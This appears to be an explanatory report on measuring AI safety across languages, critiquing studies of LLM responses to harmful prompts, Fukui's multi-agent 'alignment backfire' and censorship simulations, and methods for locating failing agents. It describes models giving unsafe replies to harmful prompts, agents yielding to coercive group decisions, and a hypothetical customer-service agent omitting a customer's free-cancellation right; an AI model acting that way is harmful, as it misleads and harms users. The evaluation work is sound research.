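In GPT-4o-mini's transcripts, "-san" would have been near the top of the list in the first step, mostly as part of "minasan". A Japanese speaker would have quickly noticed the mistake.

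### When the same score means the same conduct

A measure has what psychologists call measurement invariance across languages if the same score means the same conduct in each one. The honorific error destroyed this property. *Position* (2025) explains that psychologists check for it to find out whether a test is biased against part of the population, and argues that nobody can assume it holds even between two language models tested in the same way.

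When a group of AI agents scores differently in two languages, the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the behaviour or the measure has changed. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) reports how language models scored on the same psychological scales in several languages. On items about basing one's self-worth on God's love, the models scored higher in Arabic than in English, by an average of 20.2% of the maximum score. They may express more religious views in Arabic, or the translated items may mean something slightly different.

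A simple formula shows which comparisons a faulty measure can still support:

score = a + b × conduct

*a* is the score a group gets without any of the conduct, for instance from false matches, and *b* is how much the score rises with each real instance. Suppose a word list has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 in English, but *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.5 in Japanese. A group that gives 40 warnings scores 40 in English and 10 + 20 = 30 in Japanese. If a safety instruction raises the number of warnings to 60 in both languages, the scores become 60 and 40. The instruction adds 20 warnings in each language, but the score rises by 20 in English and only 10 in Japanese.

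The direction of the change is still right in both languages, because *a* cancels out and *b* is positive. Fukui similarly argues that errors in the word lists shouldn't distort comparisons within a language, because every condition uses the same list. Both arguments hold only if the safety instruction doesn't change how agents express themselves. If it makes Japanese agents warn each other more often but less directly, *b* falls, and the score can drop while the number of warnings rises. Fukui acknowledges that agents may become more indirect under pressure, so this needs checking. Native speakers can measure how many warnings the list misses with and without the instruction in each language.

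### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

Even with a perfect scorer, a high failure rate in Swahili could mean that the model is unsafe, that models in general do worse in Swahili, or that a few prompts are unusually hard in that language. Researchers can try to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam result depends on both the student's ability and the questions' difficulty, and the method estimates the two together from many students' answers to the same questions.

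In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models are the students and a safe reply is a correct answer. The simplest version has only two terms, the model's safety θ and the prompt's difficulty β:

probability of a safe reply = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

If the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises as the model becomes safer or the prompt easier. To include language, the researchers use a longer version:

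probability of a safe reply = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- δ is how much safer or less safe this particular model is in the language than in English.
- γ is the general difficulty of the language.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in the language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. With invented values of θ = 2 for the model, β = 0 for the prompt, and α = 1, the probability of a safe reply in English is σ(2) = 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it falls to σ(1.5) = 82%. If the prompt is also badly translated, with τ = 1.5, it falls to σ(0) = 50%. Most of the drop from 88% to 50% comes from the badly translated prompt, but a plain failure rate would show only the total drop.

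#### How the method tells them apart

The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ. Adding 1 to the difficulty of Swahili and subtracting 1 from the extra difficulty of every Swahili prompt would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for anchors, which are prompts whose difficulty relative to other prompts is about the same in every language. They chose the 40 most stable prompts and required their τ to stay close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts have a τ near zero unless there was strong evidence otherwise.

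The researchers tested 61 configurations of models from five families on 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. Many configurations were the same model at different randomness settings. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million replies.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, but only 2.2% of the replies showed incomprehension.

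The estimates of τ also helped the researchers find faulty prompts. Six of the 50 most extreme values belonged to severely mistranslated prompts, including one that rendered "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car". Translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ, so most of the extra difficulty has other causes. Native speakers reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

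#### Limits of the method

Item response theory doesn't correct for a biased judge. If the judge is lenient towards every Swahili reply, Swahili will look like an easy language, and if it is lenient towards only one model's Swahili replies, that model will get a higher δ.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's safety. This assumption fitted the main dataset well, since models that refused one type of harm generally refused the others, but the fit was borderline in a second dataset. The full statistical model predicted results for an unseen language well. For an unseen family of models, it did slightly worse than looking up how often other models had replied safely to the same prompt in the same language.

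Applying the method to agent groups would mean replacing prompts with scenarios and models with complete systems. Each run should count as one answer, because the messages within it influence each other. The phone company has only one system and perhaps twenty scenarios, too few to estimate all the terms reliably. It can still compare each scenario's failure rate in English and Japanese. If two of the twenty account for most of the extra failures in Japanese, the company should check the translation and scoring of those two before attributing the failures to the language.

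## Group simulations that compare languages

Fukui used simulated groups of ten agents to test whether a safety instruction in the system prompt that improves behavior in English also does so in Japanese. In the first study, the instruction improved the scores of English groups and worsened those of Japanese groups, a reversal that Fukui calls "alignment backfire". The later studies support the improvement in English much more strongly than the worsening in Japanese.

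### Ten agents under pressure

In Study 1, all ten agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had a fixed persona, such as a nurse, a former teacher or a security guard. Over the 15 turns in the closed facility, an authority's demands escalated from compulsory discussions to sexual coercion, punishment for refusing, and a vote to expel someone into deadly cold. The scenario pressured the agents but left them free to refuse.

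The safety instruction is about 200 tokens long and always in English. It combines a standard safety prompt for Llama models with six principles, such as not taking part in coercion. It also tells the agent to "internally verify" three things before every response, including whether others are pressuring it to give up its principles. Agents without the instruction rely on their existing safety training, and no agent can see which others have the instruction. Fukui ran the simulations in Japanese and in English, giving the instruction to 0, 2, 5, 8 or all 10 agents. Each combination was run 15 times, for a total of 150 runs.

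The main outcome is the CPI, which adds private asides and sexual content and subtracts protective speech, so a higher score should mean a worse-behaved group. The instruction to "internally verify" makes that reading doubtful, because an agent that follows it by writing its self-check in parentheses raises the CPI. Fukui has published the conversation logs, so another researcher could count how many of the asides are self-checks.

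### Study 1: opposite changes in Japanese and English

| Agents with the safety instruction | Average CPI, Japanese | Average CPI, English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | −0.521 | +1.270 |
| 2 of 10 | −0.344 | +0.319 |
| 5 of 10 | +0.199 | +0.104 |
| 8 of 10 | +0.250 | −0.390 |
| 10 of 10 | +1.001 | −1.218 |

The Japanese CPI rises by 1.001 − (−0.521) = 1.522 between no agents and all ten, while the English CPI falls by 2.488. The statistical interaction is the difference between these changes, 1.522 − (−2.488) = 4.010.

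Fukui reports each change as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The value of g was +0.771 in Japanese and −1.844 in English. The Japanese runs varied a lot, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.064 to 1.923, with a p-value of .038. The true effect in Japanese could be close to zero or very large. The English interval, from −3.238 to −1.060, is far from zero.

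The published standard deviations also give an approximate 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 5.7 for the 4.010. Study 1 therefore supports the claim that the instruction works differently in the two languages much more strongly than the claim that it does harm in Japanese.

The table can't be used to tell which language has the worse groups, because Fukui probably standardized the scores within each language. English groups without the instruction look far worse than Japanese ones in it, but in Study 2, where every language is scored on one scale, the English groups averaged −0.772 and the Japanese groups +0.213. The size of the 4.010 figure is uncertain for the same reason.

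#### Was the reversal a prediction?

According to the abstract, Fukui preregistered all four studies, that is, published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. But in the body of the paper, Fukui describes Study 1 as exploratory and not preregistered. A small pilot in Japanese had suggested four hypotheses, including that the instruction would start to do harm beyond some threshold. Study 1 confirmed none of them, and the reversal was unexpected.

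A surprising result may be real, but a p-value of .038 can also arise by luck when a researcher analyzes a dataset in many ways. Fukui repeated the comparison twice with the same model. In Study 3, where the control groups had either no agents with the instruction or all ten with it, g was +0.53 in Japanese and −2.72 in English. With 15 runs in each group, the Japanese effect could easily be due to chance. In Study 2, the CPI rose by 0.21 points in Japanese and fell by 1.03 in English.

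Study 2 uses larger units than Study 1, so every difference looks smaller. But the English fall was 42% as large as in Study 1, while the Japanese rise was only 14% as large. The change of units may not have affected both languages equally. The English improvement was substantial every time. The Japanese result was a rise all three times, so a small harmful effect in Llama remains possible.

### Does talk of harmony explain the reversal?

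To explain the result, Fukui sorted the protective messages into five types: appeals to group harmony, defence of a particular person, refusal on principle, comfort, and procedural suggestions such as holding a vote. About 89% of the Japanese protective messages appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% of the English ones. Of the English messages, 21–27% defended a particular person and 23% suggested a procedure.

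Fukui argues that telling everyone to look after each other does nothing to stop the person causing harm and may add to the pressure to conform. In Fukui's view, the instruction makes Japanese agents repeat this unhelpful appeal more often. As evidence, Fukui cites the ratio of group words to references to individuals, which rose from 27 to 181 in the Japanese groups, but the honorific error described earlier probably affects that ratio.

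The account plausibly describes the conversations, but it doesn't explain the score. The CPI subtracts every kind of protective speech, so more appeals to harmony would lower it. Fukui reports that the instruction made the Japanese agents speak protectively more often, so the CPI can have risen only because asides or sexual content, which don't include talk of harmony, increased by even more. The share of harmony appeals was also almost the same in groups where no agent had the instruction (89.4%) and groups where all of them did (89.2%).

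The 89% figure depends on how the program classified messages that matched several types. It assigned each one to the first matching type on its list, and group harmony was listed first. For example, "Everyone, please respect Emma's right to say no" would count as an appeal to harmony because it contains the word "everyone", although it defends a particular person.

In Study 3, Fukui ranked refusals ahead of harmony, which should have lowered the harmony share, but the share in English groups without the instruction rose from 39.7% in Study 1 to 57.9%. Fukui suggests that other groups in Study 3 may have raised the pressure to conform, but separate runs can't influence each other. An 18-point difference between studies with no clear explanation makes the gap between 89% and 41% less reliable than it appears.

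GPT-4o-mini is a more direct counterexample. In Study 4, when all ten agents had the instruction, its Japanese groups appealed to harmony in 96.2% of their protective messages, slightly more than Llama's 93.9%. Yet GPT-4o-mini did not show the reversal, as it should have if such appeals caused it.

### Study 2: sixteen languages

Study 2 used Llama and the same scenario again but extended the comparison to 16 languages. In Stage 1, either none or all of the agents had the instruction. Fukui then preregistered the hypotheses and ran Stage 2, in which three, five or seven agents had it. Each combination of language and number of instructed agents had about 15 runs, for a total of 1,174.

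In Fukui's main results, the DI, which adds asides and protective speech and subtracts sexual content, rose in 15 of 16 languages. The CPI rose in eight and fell in the other eight.

#### Two sets of figures

Fukui's supplement lists the average CPI for every language and condition, along with the change between no agents and all ten. That change should equal the difference between the two corresponding averages, but in most rows it doesn't.

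| Language | CPI change calculated from the averages | CPI change as listed | DI change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | +0.44 | +1.23 | +1.23 |
| Chinese | +0.33 | +0.28 | +1.38 |
| Japanese | +0.21 | +0.77 | +0.44 |
| Dutch | +0.19 | +1.87 | +1.01 |
| Korean | +0.17 | +0.15 | +0.88 |
| Arabic | +0.12 | +0.69 | +1.09 |
| Thai | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Italian | +0.01 | +1.52 | +0.41 |
| Swedish | −0.13 | −0.72 | +0.14 |
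| Portuguese | −0.23 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| Turkish | −0.27 | −1.64 | +0.73 |
| German | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.17 |
| Polish | −0.51 | −0.47 | +0.66 |
| Russian | −0.69 | −1.83 | +0.69 |
| English | −1.03 | −2.49 | +0.30 |
| Spanish | −1.04 | −0.39 | +0.64 |

Two of the listed values seem to come from Study 1. The −2.49 for English matches that study's raw difference (−2.488), and the +0.77 for Japanese matches its Hedges' g (+0.771). If so, the column mixes two studies and two units. The source of the other values is unclear.

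The calculated changes are more trustworthy because they reproduce the paper's own statistics. Fukui reports a gap of 2.663 standard deviations between the rising and falling groups, which matches the calculated changes but not the listed ones.

The listed and calculated changes have the same sign in every language, so the count is still eight languages that got worse and eight that improved, but the sizes differ greatly. The average rise in the first eight is 0.19 by calculation, compared with 0.85 as listed. Fukui names Dutch, Italian and French as having the largest increases and concludes that the problem isn't confined to collectivist cultures. In the calculated figures, Dutch rose by only 0.19 and Italian hardly at all. Spanish has one of the smallest improvements in the listed figures but the largest in the calculated ones.

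Without any instruction, scores also differed between languages by much more than these changes. Korean groups averaged −3.02 and Thai groups +2.48. Word lists, punctuation and message length probably account for much of this 5.5-point gap, which makes a change of 0.2 on the same measure hard to interpret.

#### A split that sorting guarantees

Fukui divided the languages into a rising and a falling group by the sign of their Stage 1 change, then compared the changes of the two groups and found complete separation (p < .001). This way of grouping guaranteed the separation, because every positive change is larger than every negative one.

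Suppose the phone company tries a new greeting in 16 languages and it has no effect on complaints. Complaints will still rise a little in some languages and fall in others by chance, most likely eight of each. If the company calls the languages where complaints rose "sensitive" and the others "robust", a test comparing the changes in the two groups will also give p < .001.

The preregistered test seems more reliable because it includes the Stage 2 runs. Fukui fitted a line to each group's CPI against the share of agents with the instruction, which ranged from 0 to 1. The slope was −0.49 in the falling group (p < .0001) and a non-significant +0.20 in the rising group. The two slopes differed significantly (p = .0003).

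However, those slopes match the published averages only if the calculation includes all five shares. The test therefore reused the Stage 1 runs that were used to define the groups, which increases the difference between the slopes.

A fairer test uses only the Stage 2 runs. As the number of agents with the instruction rose from three to seven, the CPI moved in the expected direction in 12 of the 16 languages. Guessing would get at least 12 right about 4% of the time, so the split may not be pure noise. But the average changes were small, with a rise of 0.11 in the rising group and a fall of 0.10 in the falling group.

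The evidence that the instruction was harmful in eight languages is therefore weak. Across all 16 languages, it lowered the CPI by an average of 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to +0.07 when each language counts as one observation. The instruction may have helped in some languages and done little in the others, which fits these data at least as well as the explanation that it helped in eight and harmed in eight.

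Fukui also checked whether the amount of web text in a language explained the split. Dividing the languages at the median amount matched the rising and falling groups in only 10 of 16 cases, compared with about eight by guessing. This doesn't rule out training data as a cause, because the groups are so uncertain.

#### Three more asides per run

Fukui's breakdown of the scores shows what changed between no agents and all ten. The figures are in standard deviations of each measure.

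| Average change | Languages where CPI rose | Languages where CPI fell |
|---|---|---|
| Private asides | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Sexual content | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Protective speech | +0.08 | +0.27 |
| CPI | +0.19 | −0.53 |
| DI | +0.81 | +0.42 |

Only asides clearly separate the two groups. The standard deviation of asides is 3.8% of messages, so a rise of 0.50 standard deviations is about 1.9% of messages, or three extra messages in a run of 150. The claim that the instruction backfires in eight languages depends on those three extra messages per run. They might contain real conflict, as Fukui believes, or only self-checks and formatting.

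#### What the rise in DI means

The DI result is statistically much firmer. If each language counts as one observation, the average rise is 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.85. But the result isn't equally firm for every language. Thai has the steepest rise in the text of the paper (+2.39) but almost no change in the averages (+0.03).

Fukui interprets the rise as growing dissociation. In languages such as English and Polish, where the CPI fell, Fukui also interprets the rise as a hidden side effect of that improvement.

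The breakdown doesn't support that interpretation. Asides are the only component of the DI that could indicate private conflict, and in the eight languages where the CPI fell, they became slightly rarer on average. The DI rose on average in those languages because agents produced less sexual content and more protective speech, as the instruction intended. In the other eight, asides account for about 60% of the rise. The statement "Dissociation increased in 15 of 16 languages" is therefore misleading.

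### Study 4: two other models

Studies 1 and 2 used only Llama, so the reversal could be specific to that model. In Study 4, Fukui ran the same scenario with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. In each run, either all of the agents had the instruction or none did. Each combination of model, language and instruction was run ten times, for a total of 80 runs. The table shows the change in CPI as Hedges' g, with its 95% confidence interval.

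| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Study 1) | −1.84 (−3.24 to −1.06) | +0.77 (+0.06 to +1.92) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 (−2.38 to −0.45) | −0.50 (−1.27 to +0.37) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 (−1.64 to +0.21) | −0.14 (−1.10 to +0.68) |

The English score improved in all three models, although Qwen's improvement could be due to chance. Fukui concludes that the English benefit is general across models. The consistent direction gives this some support, but three models is a small sample. It is also unclear how the instruction improved scores in the two new models, since it did not reliably increase protective speech in either.

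The Japanese reversal didn't recur. Both new models had slightly better scores with the instruction, and Fukui calls the reversal specific to Llama, which is somewhat stronger than the data allow. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between Llama's Japanese effect and GPT-4o-mini's is 0.1 to 2.4, and for Llama and Qwen it is −0.2 to 2.1. Besides the model, the randomness setting also changed, from 0.9 for Llama to 0.7 for the new models.

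Ten runs per combination are too few to rule out a moderate reversal. Fukui gives a 72% chance of detecting an effect about as large as the one Llama showed in Japanese, but an ordinary two-sided test with ten runs per group would detect it only about 40% of the time.

The choice of models may also have affected the results. Fukui dropped a larger Qwen model after a pilot because the instruction didn't increase its protective speech enough. He also excluded DeepSeek, whose online service filters outputs separately, and Claude, which had helped with the analysis.

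In all three rows, the instruction helped less in Japanese than in English. For the two new models, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the instruction was always in English, which may have put the Japanese groups at a disadvantage. Still, a weaker benefit is a more likely risk for the phone company than a reversal, and it is easier to overlook because the Japanese team would still seem to improve.

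Nobody outside Fukui's project seems to have repeated these experiments yet. Fukui added a text to the system prompt and did not train any models. In 8 of the 16 languages, an index of asides and keywords rose, by an average of 0.19 points. Failure First, an online series of reports on AI safety, credits the experiments to "Zhao et al." and wrongly presents them as evidence that safety training makes models less safe in those eight languages.

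### Stronger instructions in smaller groups

In a companion paper, Fukui argues that alignment is iatrogenic, a medical term that describes harm caused by treatment. The paper reports 262 runs in which groups of four agents live together for seven simulated days while the topics and decisions become more coercive. At each turn, an agent chooses to speak publicly, whisper to one other agent or record a private thought. This measures private thought better than searching messages for parentheses and asterisks, because the agent marks the text as private. However, an agent that records a private thought can't speak in that turn.

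One series of 121 runs used Llama with three levels of safety instruction: none, Meta's standard safety prompt, and that prompt plus six principles and a self-check, apparently the same combination as in the ten-agent studies. In some groups, a program also silently blocked one agent's messages on sexual topics.

| Average DI | Japanese, silent blocking | Japanese, no blocking | English, silent blocking | English, no blocking |
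|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | −1.69 | −1.30 | −0.23 | −2.41 |
| Standard prompt | −0.05 | +0.22 | −0.58 | +0.23 |
| Principles and self-check added | +1.72 | +1.23 | +1.64 | +1.35 |

The DI rose from the lowest to the highest level in every column. Fukui acknowledges that he devised the index after seeing this pattern, so these runs can't also test it. The step from no instruction to the standard prompt added 1.36 points on average, and the second step added 1.53. Fukui describes the first step as negligible and suspects that the self-check caused the real shift, but the first step made little difference only in English groups with silent blocking.

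Fukui also concludes that outside censorship becomes irrelevant under the strongest instruction, because silent blocking no longer affected the DI at that level. In Japanese, however, blocking had changed the DI by less than half a point at the lower levels too, so there was little effect for the strongest instruction to remove. Only the English groups without an instruction showed a large effect, of 2.18 points.

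The instruction didn't consistently change the CPI. The overall effect was −0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.58 to 0.29. This estimate combines both languages, so a rise in Japanese would cancel out a fall in English, and the result neither confirms nor contradicts Study 1's reversal. Separate results for each language would help check the reversal again with the same model.

### Visible and invisible censorship

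The other series compared ways of silencing an agent. It had 141 runs in Japanese and English and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3.

| Condition | What happens to one agent | Who is in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Visible censorship | A program replaces its messages on sexual topics with a marker, and everyone knows about the censorship | One agent from each model |
| Invisible censorship | The program removes the same messages without telling anyone | One agent from each model |
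| Voluntary silence | A private instruction tells it to avoid the topic | The same, but with a second Claude instead of DeepSeek |
| Control | Nothing | Four copies of one model |

Fukui expected invisible censorship to be worse than visible censorship, because the group notices a gap in the conversation and has to invent a reason for it. The CPI was higher under invisible censorship in seven of the eight combinations of model and language. All four models followed this pattern in Japanese, so the exception must be in English.

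If the eight combinations were independent, at least seven such results would occur by chance 3.5% of the time, which is the paper's one-sided p-value. A two-sided test gives 7%. But the combinations aren't independent, because the four models shared the same runs and read each other's messages. When one agent in a group becomes agitated, the other three may follow. In the extreme case, where all four always changed in the same direction, there would be only two independent comparisons, one in each language, and both would come out as expected by chance a quarter of the time.

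DeepSeek's online service silently removes some political and sexual content, so the groups with visible censorship may also have had some invisible censorship. This could have hidden part of the difference between the two conditions.

#### When the control groups score worse

Comparisons with the uncensored control groups gave mixed results. In Japanese, Claude's CPI was 1.98 standard deviations higher under invisible censorship, and DeepSeek's was 1.18 higher. But the censored groups scored lower than the uncensored ones for GPT-4o and Grok-2 in Japanese, by 1.48 and 1.19. Of the eight contrasts, only Claude's in Japanese remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

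These comparisons changed both censorship and the mix of models. The censored groups combined four different models, while each control group contained four copies of one model. Fukui suggests that uniform groups may have a problem of their own, because they lack agents with different training to restrain each other. That might explain the GPT-4o and Grok-2 results. The mix of models might also have caused part of Claude's increase. Fukui plans to add a mixed group without censorship, which would help separate the effect of censorship from the effect of mixing models.

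In the first preprint of this experiment, Fukui reported 80 runs and concluded that invisible censorship produced the most disturbed groups, with effects of 0.92 to 1.41. Only Claude had control groups at that point. The exceptions appeared once the other three models had them too, but the later abstract still presents the original conclusion.

#### The same model in two languages

Under invisible censorship, Claude had a high CPI in Japanese (+2.23). In English, its CPI was below average and its DI was above average (+0.74). Fukui reports a strong statistical interaction between censorship and language (p = .0002) and concludes that language changes the kind of disturbance as well as the amount.

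Fukui wrote the keyword lists for each language separately instead of translating them, which suits local usage but makes the size of a change harder to compare between languages. Fukui also acknowledges that the data can't show whether the difference came from Japanese conversational norms or from the models having less safety training in Japanese.

The phone company could test visible and invisible censorship with its own filter, which might remove an internal note that contains a customer's personal data. It would run the same three agents in Japanese and in English under three conditions: no filter, a filter that silently deletes the note, and a filter that leaves a marker in its place. Using the same agents in all six combinations avoids the problem with Fukui's control groups. The company could measure whether the customer is told about the free cancellation, which doesn't require counting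 asides.

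## Locating the agent, turn and message where a failure begins

If the phone company's group fails in 24 of 100 Japanese runs, the company still has to decide which of its three agents to change. Rewriting the reply agent's instructions may achieve little if the failure begins two messages earlier. Scores for whole runs, including Fukui's two indices, can't be used to find where a failure begins, because they add up what every agent wrote in every turn.

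### From the whole run to one message

A tester can narrow the search in five steps:

1. Keep complete logs. For every turn, record everything the agent received (system prompt, earlier messages, tool outputs) as well as what it wrote.
2. Line up failing runs with passing runs, and find the first turn at which they differ.
3. Score each agent separately, against what its own role required.
4. Change or remove one message or one agent, and let the group continue from that point.
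5. Repeat both the changed and the unchanged version many times, because the same agents give different answers from run to run.

A failure is harder to locate when the logs contain only the agents' outputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had a language model look for the agent and step at fault. With complete logs, the model named the right agent in 66% of the runs and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. At the phone company, a tester without the inputs couldn't tell whether the reply agent ignored the cancellation deadline or never received it.

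#### The 24 failures, with invented counts

Suppose the company reads all 100 Japanese logs and counts three things.

| Invented figures | 24 failing runs | 76 passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting agent writes "try to keep this customer" | 20 (83%) | 19 (25%) |
| Contract agent gives a wrong deadline | 1 (4%) | 3 (4%) |
| Reply agent leaves out free cancellation | 24 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

The last row is the failure itself. Failing and passing runs first diverge at the sorting agent's note. Of the 39 runs with the phrase, 20 failed (51%), compared with 4 of the 61 without it (7%). Misread dates can't explain the failure, because the contract agent gave a wrong deadline just as rarely in failing runs as in passing ones.

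The phrase may still not be the cause. Perhaps the sorting agent writes it when a customer sounds undecided, and the reply agent is less forthcoming with undecided customers whatever the note says. A replay can test this because it keeps the customer's e-mail the same. The company takes ten of the 20 failing runs that contain the phrase and continues each one 20 times per condition.

| Replay starts after | Change | Failures in 200 replays (invented) |
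|---|---|---|
| Customer's e-mail | None | 50 (25%) |
| Sorting agent's note | None | 104 (52%) |
| Sorting agent's note | "Try to keep this customer" deleted | 22 (11%) |
| Sorting agent's note | A different sentence deleted | 100 (50%) |
| Contract agent's note | None | 108 (54%) |

Deleting the phrase lowers the failure rate from 52% to 11%, a drop of 41 percentage points. Deleting a different sentence barely changes the rate, so editing itself doesn't explain the drop. In the rows without a change, the risk doubles with the sorting agent's note and stays almost the same with the contract agent's.

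These figures also show why one replay isn't enough. All ten original runs failed, yet 48% of the unchanged replays from the sorting agent's note passed. Somebody who deleted the irrelevant sentence and replayed the run once would see it pass about half the time and wrongly conclude that the sentence had caused the failure.

The 200 replays come from only ten runs, so they aren't 200 independent observations. A more cautious check is to count the runs in which deleting the phrase lowered the failure rate. If it did so in all ten, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because chance alone would shift all ten in the same direction only about 0.2% of the time.

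Deleting the phrase shows that these failures depended on it. To learn whether the phrase can produce failures, the company can insert it into runs that passed without it, in both Japanese and English. Suppose inserting it raised failures from 6% to 45% in Japanese but only from 2% to 5% in English (invented figures). Much of the gap between the two languages would then come from how the agents react to the phrase. If the increases were similar, the company should check whether the sorting agent writes the phrase more often in Japanese.

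#### What to hold fixed

When a tester replays a conversation with one message changed, everything before that message has to stay the same, and the agents have to write everything after it afresh, since their old replies answered the old message. The tester should also keep the original date, contract record and model version. For example, a customer who wrote on day ten loses the right to free cancellation if the replay is dated day twenty.

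Removing a whole agent is a cruder change than editing its message, because it also shortens the conversation and changes the interaction format. The company could instead replace the sorting agent's notes with a fixed neutral line, such as "customer asks to cancel", and leave the rest of the chain intact. If the failure rate stayed at 24%, the sorting agent's judgement wouldn't be the cause.

#### Where a failure "begins" depends on the rule

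In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success, and they blame the earliest one if a run has several. Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and misses it, they blame that agent.

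The two rules can give different answers for the same run. At the phone company, the first points to the sorting agent, whose phrase set off the failure. The second arguably points to the reply agent, which wrote the final message and had its own instruction to mention free cancellation. Both answers are useful, but they lead to different repairs, so testers should state in their report which rule they followed.

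Both rules also count a correction as either rescuing a run or not. When outputs vary by chance, a correction changes the probability of failure, here from 52% to 11%, and reporting that change is more accurate than naming a single culprit. Blame is even harder to assign when agents fail to object. If any one of three equal agents could have stopped a bad decision by objecting, the earliest-error rule blames whichever happened to speak first.

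### Fukui's groups by agent and by turn

Fukui's Study 1 shows how much a tester can learn from scoring agents and turns separately, and when replays become necessary. The CPI rose in Japanese and fell in English as more of the ten agents received the safety instruction. In groups where only some agents had the instruction, Fukui also scored those agents separately from the rest.

| Average CPI | Agents with the instruction | Agents without it | Weighted average of the two | Published score for the whole group |
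|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 5 of 10 instructed | +0.280 | −0.708 | −0.21 | +0.199 |
| Japanese, 8 of 10 instructed | +0.288 | −0.223 | +0.19 | +0.250 |
| English, 5 of 10 instructed | +0.902 | +0.131 | +0.52 | +0.104 |
| English, 8 of 10 instructed | −1.204 | −0.592 | −1.08 | −0.390 |

In Japanese, the instructed agents scored worse than the others in both rows, and Fukui concludes that they were the source of the group's pathology. In English, the instructed agents scored better than the others when there were eight of them but worse when there were five (+0.902 against +0.131), although the paper says they consistently scored better.

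Every agent writes one message per turn, so the subgroup scores in the last two columns should average out to the whole group's score if all three are on the same scale. They don't, and for Japanese groups with five instructed agents even the sign differs. Either Fukui standardized the subgroups differently or some of the figures are wrong, so it isn't safe to compare the gap between the subgroups with the change in a whole group's score.

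#### A difference without a proven cause

Fukui chose at random which agents in a run received the instruction, so a real gap between instructed and other agents would come from the instruction rather than from their personas. The instructed agents' higher scores may only reflect written self-checks, which count as asides, so the scores don't show that these agents harmed the group.

If the instructed agents had made the others worse, the uninstructed agents should have scored worse than agents in groups without any instruction, which averaged −0.521 in Japanese (lower is better). They scored better than that when five agents had the instruction (−0.708) and worse when eight did (−0.223). Given the problem with the scales, these figures don't show whether the instructed agents made the others worse.

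A replay would be a more direct test. A researcher could take a Japanese run with five instructed agents, go back to one of them at a chosen turn, and have it write its message for that turn again without the instruction. The other nine agents would continue from there with their setup unchanged. If their conduct changed over many replays, the instructed agent's message had influenced the group. If it didn't, the instruction may only have changed how that agent writes.

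#### Turn 4

When all ten agents in the Japanese groups had the instruction, they produced 134 private asides over 15 runs of 15 turns each. Of these, 93 (69%) came in turn 4, when the scenario introduces sexual themes. The share in turn 4 was 34% when no agents had the instruction, 48% when five did and 61% when eight did. English asides were spread over turns 4 to 15.

Turn 4 is therefore the best place to start reading when investigating the Japanese result. Fukui interprets the cluster as avoidance, in which agents retreat into private thought when they meet sexual content. But the asides could also be the self-checks that the instruction demands, since the first sexual content is the obvious occasion for one. There are only 93 asides, so a Japanese speaker could read them all in an afternoon and separate the self-checks from the rest. Moving the event to turn 8 in some runs would also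 help, because every run so far introduces the sexual theme at the same turn.

Fukui also reports refusal rates for some turns, and they don't fit the idea that the instruction backfired in Japanese. At turn 14, when the authority imposes silence, Japanese groups refused 52% of the time with no instructed agents and 74% with ten, compared with 62% and 75% in English. At turn 5, which involves forced intimacy, fully instructed groups refused 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English. Fukui objects that the Japanese refusals were again appeals to the whole group, but the agents still refused.

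The fully instructed English groups had the best average CPI in the study, but their refusals fell to 11% at turn 12 and 2% at turn 13. They objected in principle, then went along when the group had to make concrete decisions. This drop is not visible in an average over 15 turns. To attribute it to the instruction, a tester would need to compare the same two turns in English groups without the instruction.

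### Using models to find the faulty step

Zhang and colleagues had three experts read the logs of 184 failed runs and label the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The work took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The resulting dataset, Who&When, made it possible to test whether language models could do this work, known as failure attribution. In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

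MAST, a failure taxonomy by Cemri and others, classifies failures over complete logs, according to *CatchBench* (2026). A tester who wants to repair a system needs to know the kind of failure, which a taxonomy describes, and also its location, which requires attribution.

Newer methods mostly reorganize the log before a model judges it. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have a model draw a graph of which agent used whose work, then follow the links back from the visible error to its origin. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, keep only the steps that fed into the final result, which they find by tracing handoffs between agents and recurring names or numbers.

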